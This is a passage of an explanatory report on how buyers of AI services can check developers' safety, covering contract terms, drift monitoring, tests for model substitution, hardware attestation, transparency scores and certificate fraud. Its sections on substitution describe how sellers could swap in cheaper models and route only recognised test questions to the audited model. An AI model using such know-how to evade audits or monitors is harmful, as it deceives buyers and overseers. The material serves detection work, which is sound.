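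Notice of changes is another weak point. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to email customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do. The customer then had five business days to give 30 days' notice that it was leaving, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms* shows the same five-day window in August 2026. A bank whose supplier committee meets monthly would probably miss that window. The trigger is also wrong for safety, because weakening a safeguard lets a model do more. Anthropic's main terms don't include any promise to notify customers of model changes.

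The bank should therefore ask the developer to notify it before replacing the pinned version, and promptly after weakening a safeguard or losing control of the weights. For weakened guardrails, it could borrow the seven-day limit in GSA's federal clause. The bank would still depend on the developer to recognise a reportable change, so its own clause should give examples.

Leaving is easier with some developers than others. Anthropic's customers can terminate at any time, while Anthropic must give them 30 days' notice. Anthropic can also suspend the service in some circumstances, such as when one of its own vendors cuts it off, without liability for the customer's losses. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, customers could leave early only if OpenAI became insolvent or failed to fix a serious breach within 30 days, apart from special cases such as a reduced service. Unless the customer was leaving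 for cause, it immediately owed any minimum spending it had promised. The bank would want the loss of a safety certificate to count as cause.

The buyer would also look at indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Anthropic's 2023 indemnity was the broadest that the Future of Life Institute found, making business customers cover essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had broken no rule. Anthropic has since narrowed it to claims about the data that customers put in and about uses that violate its policies or restrictions. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also covered claims related to any application that the customer built. Under that wording, if the bank's tool gave someone the wrong deadline for an appeal and that person sued both the bank and OpenAI, the bank would have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own.

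In return, both developers protect customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, such as copyright. OpenAI lists six exceptions for claims about the model's output, including when the customer ignored its safety features. Its protection also does not cover beta services. Neither company's standard indemnity covers other kinds of harm a model causes.

Both also generally limit what they owe to the fees from the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses. If the bank pays $200,000 a year and a fault costs it $3 million, it could recover at most $200,000. The indemnity the bank gives has no such limit. A developer with millions of customers can't insure them all against every mistake, so these terms aren't unreasonable, but the bank should know before signing that it is carrying most of the risk.

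Larger customers get better terms. Under a version of OpenAI's terms for the US government, material changes to its policies bind the customer only if the customer agrees. For Anthropic's ordinary customers, new terms take effect 30 days after it posts them. The bank should expect to get one or two of its requests granted, and might put the summary of safety audits first because a developer can give it to every customer.

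### Step 6: watch for changes

Once the service is running, somebody has to keep the file current. The officer puts the certificate's expiry date in a calendar and tracks the developer's notices, terms and incident reports, while the engineer can monitor the model itself.

Chauvin and colleagues devised a cheap way to do this. A language model produces text one token at a time, picking each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely token. For a few inputs, though, two tokens are almost exactly tied, so the answer flips between them. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. The researchers proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal of a change grows without limit for tied inputs and vanishes for ordinary ones.

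Their tool finds five tied inputs, records 50 answers to each, and later sends each one three more times. The researchers watched 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Checking every hour would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year, although the researchers had chosen inexpensive models. In a wider search, they found tied inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints, so the method won't work everywhere.

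Some services also return the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that these can reveal a change to the model as small as a single step of further training. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found in March 2025 that Anthropic's API did not provide them, while OpenAI's gave them for the 20 most likely tokens.

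When an alarm sounds, the engineer knows that something has changed but not what. The cause could be a new model, an altered instruction or harmless new software on the server. The bank would have to ask the seller and, if the model is new, repeat steps 2 to 4. If the developer disbanded its safety team but didn't change the model, no alarm would sound, so the officer has to keep reading the news.

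### Step 7: decide what to do on a failure

The bank should decide before launch which failures would make it stop, because by then managers may depend on the service and be tempted to excuse anything. The officer brings the failed item and an estimate of how much the bank relies on the model. Someone other than the manager who wanted the tool should make the decision and record the reason and a deadline. A few cases show how much the right response varies:

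- The certificate expired last week, and the certifier confirms that renewal is under way. The bank can carry on for a month and check again.
- The audit report leaves out the service that the bank uses. The bank should delay the launch or switch to a service that the report covers.
- Tests suggest that the seller is running a different model. The bank should stop sending customers' data, repeat the test and demand an explanation.
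- The developer refuses to say whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. The complaint tool works as well as before, so the bank may well carry on.

A rule that left the last case to the bank's discretion would probably change little. If lawmakers want buyers to act on developer safety, they have to specify which failures rule out a purchase and how much time existing customers get to leave.

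Leaving may also be hard in practice. If the tool has replaced half the complaints team, turning it off would leave letters unanswered, and a prompt written for one model can work badly with another. The engineer can prepare by testing a second developer's model. This is extra work, but a bank would want a fallback for outages anyway.

Even if the bank leaves, other buyers may not learn why, particularly if the reason was in a confidential report. The bank could tell its supervisor, but a duty to check would need a way to pass such findings on.

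### Testing whether the seller serves the certified model

All seven steps assume that the auditor examined the same model that answers the bank's requests. A dishonest seller could save money by substituting a cheaper one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outsiders normally see only a fixed interface and can't access the seller's internal logs, so they have to infer the model's identity from what the interface returns.

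Asking the model for its name doesn't work. Cai and colleagues found that models named their family and developer at best, and that a hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama often fooled the test. In earlier work, software that recognises a model's writing style told very different models apart with about 98% accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues compared models with compressed versions of themselves, which are cheaper to run, its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

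Statistical tests are more promising. Fingerprinting sends chosen questions and matches the replies against a library of known models. Model equality testing collects many answers from the suspect endpoint and a trusted one, then calculates whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three honest and three dishonest, so they knew the right answers.

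Detection is harder if the seller substitutes the cheap model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that scores how unlikely each reply is under the claimed model. The score is z = S/√V, where S is the total surprisal of the reply's tokens (higher for less likely tokens) minus its expected value, and V is the expected variance of S. Honest sellers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts the assumed temperature to cancel the shift. It then raises an alarm if too many replies still score above 3. The limit is five to eight replies in 200, depending on the model and settings.

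| Test | What the tester needs | Substitution tried | False alarms | Missed substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting (Zhang and colleagues) | A library of known models' replies | All requests | 3% | 5% |
| Model equality testing (Zhang and colleagues) | Answers from a trusted copy | All requests | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| API-TAIL, 200 requests (Mei and colleagues) | The claimed model's weights | A tenth of requests | At most 6.9% on any of 26 honest endpoints | 1% in the median case, all of them in the worst |

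API-TAIL performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one case it caught at most 7% of substitutions, however many requests it made. Older methods did worse. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed asking ordinary questions once each, so that a dishonest seller couldn't easily spot the tester. Mei and colleagues adapted both that test and model equality testing to their own conditions, and neither detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

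API-TAIL needs the model's weights, so a bank that buys a closed model can't use it. For an open model, each audit would cost under 16 cents in API charges. The bank can use fingerprinting instead, but it should repeat the test before accusing a seller, because an alarm may be false. If one official seller in 100 cheats and buyers test 1,000 of them, fingerprinting would catch nine or ten cheats and wrongly flag about 30 honest sellers, so about three in four alarms would be false.

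An alarm is much more credible for shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues fingerprinted 24 endpoints from three such services, and 11 failed. Two advertised as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Price had no detectable connection with how much accuracy a customer lost.

A model can also pass the fingerprint check and still behave differently. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own API. The researchers suspect that the services had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering. A buyer would learn little about these versions from a certificate for the full-strength model.

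A more basic problem with closed models is that the bank can compare the cloud provider's answers with the developer's, but has nothing to compare the developer's with. If the developer showed the auditor one model and sells another, the developer and the cloud provider could both serve the wrong model and their answers would still match. An auditor could help by publishing a fingerprint of the model it examined. Even then, the developer might recognise the test questions and send only those to the audited model, as Cai and colleagues describe.

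### Tying an answer to an audit with hardware

With hardware attestation, a buyer doesn't have to guess from the text. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed-off area whose memory even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. The chip can sign a statement of which software is running inside, with each file identified by its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

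Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to link a customer's answer to an audit result:

1. The developer and the auditor confirm that the enclave is running the agreed software. The developer then loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads the encrypted test. Neither sees the other's secrets.
2. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with the hashes of the model and the test.
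3. When a customer later sends a question, an enclave checks that the model's hash matches the log. It returns the answer with a signed statement linking the question, answer, model and score.

The bank could verify each statement automatically. A seller that swapped the model for even one request in a hundred would have no valid statement to send.

The prototype was far too slow for a bank. It ran a small, compressed version of Llama 3.1 at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. A 300-token reply to a complaint would take nearly three minutes instead of a second and a half. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on the ordinary chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times, but the largest models need several chips, and at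 the time such enclaves couldn't span them.

Customers must also trust the maker of the secure hardware. In the prototype, Amazon both made the hardware and owned the machines. Researchers have found ways to attack enclaves, so the bank would have to check that the signed statement came from an enclave version without known flaws. Buyers can't use any of this until a seller chooses to offer it.

Even a perfect system would prove only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, not that the test was a good one. More importantly, neither attestation nor any statistical test can show how the developer made the model, including whether it looked for dangerous abilities or listened to staff who raised concerns. Nor can they show whether the developer guarded its other copies of the model, because the hash would still match if thieves had copied the weights from another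 server. Only someone who examines the company can investigate those things.

### A shorter check for rented compute

Suppose the bank later downloads an openly published model, trains it further on old complaints and rents machines to run it. The engineer can now easily identify the original model by calculating the hash of the download and comparing it with the one the developer published, if there is one. The seller can no longer update the model without the bank's knowledge, because the bank controls its own copy. But the bank now needs to check the owner of the machines as well as the developer.

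The officer first checks whether the certificate covers the exact location and machine type in the order. It may not, because a cloud provider may run data centres in dozens of places and add new kinds of machine faster than its auditor visits them. The provider could also move the work or its backups elsewhere later, so the contract should require both to stay in the agreed region.

To check physical and staff access, the officer reads the audit report's results on doors, visitors and administrators' accounts. Remote access deserves the most attention, since an engineer who maintains the machines from another country bypasses the building's physical security. The bank should find out how many of the provider's staff could reach its data, who approves this access and whether the bank can see a record of it. Good controls reduce the risk, but they can't rule out that a trusted employee has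 been bribed.

Isolation depends on what the bank rents. The bank can share a machine with other customers, with software keeping them apart, or pay for a whole machine. Either way, it should ask how the provider wipes memory and disks before another customer uses them. An enclave adds protection against both other customers and the provider, but it has the same size limits and requires the same trust in its maker. The engineer should find out what separates the bank from other customers and who tested that separation.

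The last item is the stored weights, which are ordinary files. Anyone who copies them has the model. The bank's version might also have memorised parts of customers' complaints, so a theft could be a data breach. The engineer should encrypt the files, keep the keys under the bank's control, restrict who can export the weights and set an alarm for unusually large transfers. When the contract ends, the provider should confirm that it has deleted every copy, including backups. Disk encryption protects the weights only in storage. An ordinary machine has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator who can read its memory could copy them then.

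## Whether buyers can judge what they are shown

Suppose a bank asks a developer whether anyone tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons. The developer might refuse to answer, or it might send 60 pages of results that nobody at the bank can interpret. It might also admit that it ran no such test, but the only rival that ran one charges three times as much.

Depending on the reply, the bank hasn't seen enough, can't interpret what it has seen, or can't act on what it knows. Each problem needs a different remedy. A law that made developers publish more would help with the refusal, but it wouldn't help the bank understand the 60 pages. A consultant could explain those pages but couldn't find the bank a cheaper rival.

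### Most developers disclose little

Since 2023, university researchers have scored AI companies annually on what they tell the public, in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 questions, with a point for each adequate answer. Thirty-four questions cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. A buyer checking developer safety would care most about a handful of these questions, such as whether the company discloses how it protects its weights from theft, what level of risk it treats as a threshold, and which outsiders tested the model before release.

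The researchers asked each company to report on its own practices, and seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers used AI agents to search for the information and checked the results by hand.

| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
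| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the history of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the two companies share no information about their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

The overall average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Changes in method explain part of both swings. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, and many companies used them to publish information for the first time. In 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers updated the questions, made several harder to satisfy and added new companies. The 17-point fall therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much information companies withdrew, although some did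 withdraw information. AI21 Labs, though one of the top scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that the index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. A high score therefore isn't a safety rating either. A developer gets as much credit for publishing how much water it used in training as for explaining how it protects its weights, so a buyer worried about theft should look up the answer on weights and ignore the total.

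The index may also understate what a paying customer can learn, because it covers only public information. A bank that signs a confidentiality agreement can read a SOC 2 report that the researchers couldn't count, though a hospital that buys access to the model through other companies probably can't.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored considerably higher on transparency than those that sell to consumers. This may be because business customers ask more questions and get answers, or because companies like IBM have less information worth keeping secret. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the weakest topics, including training data and the effects of models after release.

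### Test results are hard to interpret, even for engineers

Developers are more forthcoming about tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies run a wide range of evaluations on their main models, but often disclose too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions may answer them from memory, in which case a buyer can learn little from its score about how it will handle new ones.

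Tests for dangerous abilities are also hard to interpret when they find nothing. Testers who get a model to plan a cyberattack have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may be unable to do it, or they may not have tried hard enough. A light audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose could therefore report only "no evidence" of an ability. A specialist would want to know how long the testers tried and with what tools, but a supplier-risk officer at a bank might reasonably, though wrongly, take the same words to mean that the model is safe.

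Buyers still have to check that a product suits their needs, even if a government body has tested the model. The trade magazine Raconteur reminds British companies that the UK AI Security Institute looks for ways around a model's guardrails, but does not assess what the model would do in a particular organisation or industry, or advise anyone on deploying it. The institute's involvement is evidence that outsiders have examined the model.

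Engineers at integrators choose models as part of their job and should be the people best placed to interpret test results, but one study found that the way they dealt with known risks when choosing a model was often inadequate. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on other people's models, surveyed 86, and compared their concerns with 874 recorded AI incidents. The engineers generally knew that a model could leak data or give biased answers, but their methods for dealing with such risks varied widely. Their difficulties included poor documentation, too little concrete guidance and a lack of standard benchmarks.

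The study excluded safety-critical software, where engineers already have to follow stricter procedures, so medical device makers may do better. It covered direct technical failures, which an engineer can at least look for by running the model, but not precautions such as guarding the model's weights.

If few buyers can interpret a certificate, developers have less reason to earn one. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, model a market in which one company can offer a more reliable but slower product and buy a truthful certificate for it. On average, buyers value the better product over its rival by

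Δ = λv − ℓ

where v is what the extra reliability is really worth, ℓ is the cost of the slowness, and λ is the share of buyers who understand the certificate. Suppose the reliability is worth $10 to each buyer and the slowness costs $3. If everyone understands the certificate, the better product has a $7 advantage. If only one buyer in five does, Δ is 0.2 × 10 − 3, or −$1, and buyers on average prefer the worse product even though the certificate is true. In some cases neither company then builds the better one.

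This is theory, with no data on how many buyers understand what they are shown. It also concerns reliability, which benefits the buyer. Most of the benefit of developer safety goes to other people, so even a buyer who fully understands the certificate may not pay much for it.

### Other suppliers may be no better

A buyer that has seen enough and understood it still needs an alternative supplier. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, but the five large American ones in the middle of their table (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored much alike. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. However, Anthropic adequately answered almost every question that OpenAI did, and some others. A buyer that insists on far more openness can go to IBM or Writer, if their models meet its needs.

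Contract terms show the same pattern. A customer who wanted a warranty in 2023 would have gained nothing by switching among the five developers that the Future of Life Institute compared. Bargaining power also matters. The US government got OpenAI to change some of its terms, but GSA's contractors complained that they couldn't do the same. Competition among developers seems to give an ordinary buyer a choice of price and quality, but much less choice about what it can find out or demand.

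### Few firms check their suppliers, and large ones ask about data

Many buyers never reach these obstacles. For the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos asked businesses between August and December 2025 whether they formally reviewed the cyber security risks from their immediate suppliers. The previous year's figures come from the government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025*.

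| Size of business | 2025 survey | 2025/2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | 11% | 12% |
| Small | 21% | 22% |
| Medium | 32% | 30% |
| Large | 45% | 48% |
| All | 14% | 15% |

Only 6% of British businesses reviewed cyber security in their wider supply chain, which includes the developer when a buyer has bought an integrator's product. Most British firms are very small, and some, such as a café that rents a card reader, may have little to review. But about half of large companies don't review even their immediate suppliers, and cyber security is a much more familiar subject than AI safety.

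The survey also found that 24% of businesses using, adopting or actively considering AI had cyber security practices to manage its risks. Some of the others had not started using AI yet, so they may add such practices later. A duty on every buyer would still require most small firms to start doing something they have never done. About half of large firms already do it, so a duty on them alone would extend an existing habit.

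Voica is head of corporate affairs at Synthesia, which sells software for making videos with AI avatars. In *Audits, not essays*, Voica writes that large customers such as airlines and food companies ask to see Synthesia's AI controls, matched to the customer's own policies and with proof that they have been audited, rather than its position on artificial general intelligence. Voica adds that purchases went significantly faster once Synthesia had its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

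Voica is a seller with a certificate to advertise, and other sources have similar interests. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI*, reports that the compliance company Scytale drove an LED truck around New York's tech week to warn start-ups that their next customer would ask for SOC 2. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* also describes growing demand for these reports, which accountants sell. Still, start-ups are unlikely to pay for audits that no customer wants, so the demand is probably real.

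But these customers want to know whether the supplier will look after their data. Voica lists privacy, intellectual property and continuity of service among their concerns, and accepts that the laboratories building the most advanced models may need different rules. Large buyers have shown that they can make suppliers get audited, but they have not yet used that power to ask whether developers test if their models could help someone build weapons, or how they protect model weights from theft.

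### How much a certificate adds

A customer that demands a certificate but doesn't read the report behind it relies on the audit to separate good developers from bad. How much the customer gains depends mostly on how many bad developers pass.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 developers meet a safety standard, and an audit passes 95% of those 700. A strict audit also passes 30% of the 300 that fall short, while a lenient one passes 80% of them. These numbers are invented for illustration.

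| | Strict audit | Lenient audit |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the standard and pass | 0.95 × 700 = 665 | 0.95 × 700 = 665 |
| Fall short and pass | 0.30 × 300 = 90 | 0.80 × 300 = 240 |
| Total certified | 755 | 905 |
| Chance that a certified developer meets the standard | 665 ÷ 755 = 88% | 665 ÷ 905 = 73% |

A buyer that picked a developer at random would get one that meets the standard 70% of the time. Picking a developer with the strict certificate raises this to 88%, so that certificate is well worth checking for. The lenient certificate could look exactly the same, but it raises the chance to only 73%, which is hardly worth the effort of looking it up.

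A buyer rarely knows whether a developer passed a strict audit or a lenient one. To measure how many bad developers an audit lets through, someone has to re-examine a sample of those that passed, and buyers can't do that. The pass rate is some evidence, since the strict audit passes about 76% of developers and the lenient one about 91%. But an auditor might also have a high pass rate because most of its clients are good.

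The result also depends on how common good practice is. If only 300 of the 1,000 developers met the standard, a developer with a strict certificate would have a 58% chance of meeting it, and one with a lenient certificate would have a 34% chance. Buyers have no reliable figure for how common good precautions against catastrophe are.

A supplier without a certificate is not necessarily a bad one, at least while certificates are voluntary. In the British survey, 24% of businesses reported having all five kinds of technical control behind Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, but only 5% held the certificate.

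### The accusations against Delve

A dispute over SOC 2 reports in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a strict audit from a lenient one, or from no real audit at all. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 and once valued at around $300 million, sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits, and it connects them with auditors. The companies then show the audit reports to their own customers.

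In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claims to work for one of Delve's customers, alleged in *Delve* that the company supplied evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and relied on audit firms that signed without checking. DeepDelver also said that a public web page presented the customer as secure before its staff had done any of the work. *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (Blasting News, 2026) reports an allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were almost identical except for the customer's name, logo and signature.

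Delve denied this in *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers may choose their own auditor. It said the board minutes were templates for customers to edit, and argued that reports naturally resemble each other when companies adopt the same standard controls. In a second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers and admitted that Delve had fallen short of its own standards while growing quickly. Kaushik offered free repeat audits, announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, and blamed the accusations on an attacker who had bought the service under false pretences and stolen company data.

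Both sides accept that Delve gave customers pre-filled board minutes and draft reports, and that an internal spreadsheet about audits got out. Hills reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, asked the company to leave, and that Y Combinator's chief executive confirmed this. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers announced they were moving to rivals. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to many different AI models, is seeking new SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification. TechInformed notes that LiteLLM's announcement didn't name Delve, although TechCrunch had reported that Delve handled its earlier certification. None of this is a finding by a court or regulator that any report was false.

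A hospital that received one of these reports from an AI supplier would see the same auditor's signature, list of controls and test results whether the tests were real, as Delve says, or never run, as its accusers allege. The alleged pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of reports, and a buyer usually has just one, under a confidentiality agreement.

A buyer could still usefully ask, as Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests, who performed the audit, whether they had a conflict of interest, and whether the findings make sense. The article says fabrication is probably not the norm, but that there is no way to tell how widespread it is.

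DeepDelver's account of buying the service suggests why the market doesn't correct this by itself. When the employer threatened to go to a competitor, the price fell from $15,000 to $6,000, and that included a second certification. The employer then adopted security policies that staff knew were inaccurate but had no time to rewrite. If the account is right, the company paying for the audit had plenty of bargaining power and used it to get a low price and a quick result. Its customers were the ones who needed a strict audit, but they weren't paying for it.

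Accountants check each other's firms through peer review. A reviewer can see several of a firm's reports, so they are more likely than a buyer to notice when the reports match each other. But Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* warns that a new firm can sell reports before its first review. Lema sells services in this area, though the gap follows from the timing rules. The accountants' institute planned to increase its oversight of SOC 2 peer reviews from June 2026, according to CertPro.

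### Replacing the report with a grade

Perhaps buyers don't need to judge any of this themselves. Diners rely on a restaurant's hygiene rating without inspecting the kitchen, and a hospital could do the same if someone competent and trustworthy turned the findings about each developer into a grade. The grader could read confidential evidence that the hospital can't see and employ specialists to interpret it. In Zhang, Li and Bao's model, standardised certification helps by raising the share of buyers who can reward the better product.

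The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on AI safety, already publishes letter grades for developers twice a year. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in July 2026 on six subjects, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. Anthropic came first with a C+, Mistral came last, and no company got an A on any subject.

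These grades are quick to use, but an official grade would need to avoid their weaknesses. The experts relied on public data and whatever the companies chose to tell them. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so the experts may have had trouble telling poor practices from unreported ones. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit a company that publishes its models for others to modify. The report criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", which a defence ministry might count in the company's favour. Separate grades for security, testing and governance would let buyers with different priorities use the same assessment.

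An auditor with access to the company could produce a better-informed grade. The buyer would also need to know how closely the auditor had looked, which the AI Assurance Levels are meant to show. A mistaken grade would mislead every buyer, as an American peanut plant's good rating once misled the food companies it supplied. A regulator could reduce that risk by re-examining a random sample of developers that had passed and publishing how many should have failed. This would give buyers an estimate of the figure that separates the 88% certificate from the 73% one.

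Someone would still have to decide which grade is good enough. In July 2026, a law requiring at least a B would have ruled out all nine companies. A law requiring at least a C+ would have ruled out all but Anthropic, which would then have had little reason to negotiate with buyers about anything else.

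## Industries where buyers check a licence or certificate

Buyers in other industries also usually leave the inspection of suppliers to someone else and check a licence or certificate. An American pharmacist who orders from a new wholesaler checks its licence rather than touring the warehouse, and an airline mechanic checks an engine part's certificate rather than watching the factory make it. The US government set up similar checks for defence contractors and software suppliers, but cut both back in 2026.

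### Pharmacies may buy only from authorised wholesalers

Fake, stolen and spoiled medicines can enter the supply anywhere between the factory and the pharmacy. To keep them out, Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in 2013. The basic rule is that all trading partners must be authorised, according to *What do I need to know about supply chain security requirements* from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines. The rule applies to manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies, and companies that repackage drugs or handle their storage and shipping.

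A drug wholesaler counts as authorised if it has a licence under state law, or under federal rules where the state offers none, as National Law Review explains. It must also report its licences to FDA every year. A pharmacist therefore confirms on the state's website that the licence is valid, then looks for the wholesaler's annual report in FDA's database, as FDA's *Check Licensure of Wholesale Drug Distributors and Third-Party Logistics Providers* sets out. Each line of the database covers one licence for one facility, so the pharmacist has to match the warehouse as well as the company's name.

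Checking FDA's database can't replace checking a wholesaler's state licence, because wholesalers supply the database's information themselves. NCPA (2023), an association of independent pharmacists, makes this point in a checklist for its members and tells them to check both.

A pharmacist who breaks the rule commits a federal offence. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or three years for a repeat offence or one meant to defraud.

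A valid licence doesn't guarantee that a distributor's medicine is genuine. In 2022 the drug maker Gilead alleged in court that distributors had sold pharmacies more than 85,000 bottles of counterfeit HIV medicine with forged records of its origin. At least one of those distributors had a licence. The Act also requires companies to trace packages through the supply chain and quarantine any that look suspicious.

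Under the Act, each company checks only the companies it trades with directly, so the pharmacist checks the wholesaler and the wholesaler checks the manufacturer. Dividing the work this way could help a hospital at the end of an AI supply chain. With the AI scribe, the hospital would check healow, healow would check Microsoft, and Microsoft would check OpenAI, so the hospital would not be expected to question OpenAI itself. But every company in the chain, including the cloud provider, would need the same duty to check, and one careless company could let a bad supplier through.

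US states license medicine wholesalers and can revoke those licences, but no American authority licenses AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would create a public list of details filed by the developers themselves. This list would resemble the FDA database, but buyers would have no state licence to check it against.

### Forged certificates for aircraft engine parts

Aircraft parts come with an authorised release certificate, on which an approved manufacturer or repair shop certifies that the part is fit to fly. The certificate identifies the part, shows whether it is new or overhauled, and includes the signing company's approval number. A mechanic must match the part to the certificate before fitting it. A repair shop that ignores this rule can lose its approval, and regulators can ground an aircraft with undocumented parts.

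AOG Technics, a British parts trader, got around this check with forged certificates. According to the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecuted the case, it sold more than 60,000 engine parts this way between January 2019 and July 2023. Most were for the CFM56, an engine used on the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* reports that the company's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, made the certificates on a home computer and sent some customers emails in the names of employees who didn't exist.

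The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures conviction in international aircraft fraud* lists airlines, repair companies and other parts suppliers among the customers. They had the required forms, and the forms looked right.

The fraud was discovered in June 2023, after an engineer at the Portuguese airline TAP noticed a part that looked older than its paperwork suggested. LexisNexis' *SFO secures prison sentence for aircraft engine parts fraud* reports that Safran, the French company that makes the CFM56 with General Electric, identified a certificate as fake. British, American and European regulators issued safety alerts, and airlines around the world grounded aircraft to look for the parts. By October 2023, the engine's manufacturer knew of more than 100 engines that contained them.

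Zamora Yrala pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025 and received a sentence of four years and eight months in February 2026. The parts sold for £6.9 million, but the Serious Fraud Office valued the whole fraud at £39.3 million.

Safran could expose the forgery because it knew which certificates it had issued. A customer might have caught the fraud years earlier by sending a sample of AOG's forms to the companies named on them. AI certifiers could make such checks easier by publishing a searchable list of every certificate they issue, with its scope and expiry date.

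AOG also exploited the fact that regulators don't inspect every company that customers buy from. Aviation authorities approve the factories and repair shops that sign release certificates, but a broker that only buys and resells parts generally needs no approval. The "shadow APIs" that Zhang and colleagues studied are in a similar position, because a genuine certificate for the developer doesn't prove that the reseller is honest.

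TAP's engineer became suspicious because a worn aircraft part can look wrong to someone who handles it. But a hospital couldn't tell from using an AI model that safety tests had been skipped, so a false safety certificate could go unnoticed for longer than AOG's forms did.

### Defence contractors check their subcontractors

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, and many of them hold information that a foreign government would like to steal. Since 2017, contractors with "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, have had to meet 110 NIST security requirements on matters such as staff training and two-factor login. For years the Pentagon mostly let contractors report their own compliance.

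This worked badly. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that companies weren't applying the requirements consistently. The Pentagon responded by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by GAO, Congress's watchdog. In 2022 another inspector general's review found all ten of the research contractors it covered in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Ten is a small sample, but finding violations at all ten would be unlikely if most contractors complied.

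CMMC added few new security requirements. It was mainly a way to check whether companies met the existing ones, with three levels that depend on the information a company handles.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract details not meant for the public | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company itself or, for defence-related information, an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
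| 3 | Controlled unclassified information for critical programmes | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

The prime contractor, which has the contract with the Pentagon, does the buyer's check. Suppose an aircraft maker wants a machine shop to produce a bracket. The aircraft maker first works out whether the shop will process, store or transmit protected information, because the requirements pass down only to subcontractors that do (Morgan Lewis, *CMMC in Effect*, 2026). If the drawings are protected, it must confirm that the shop has the right CMMC status before awarding the subcontract. Assessment results are in a government database, but the aircraft maker can't open the shop's entry, so it has to ask the shop for proof.

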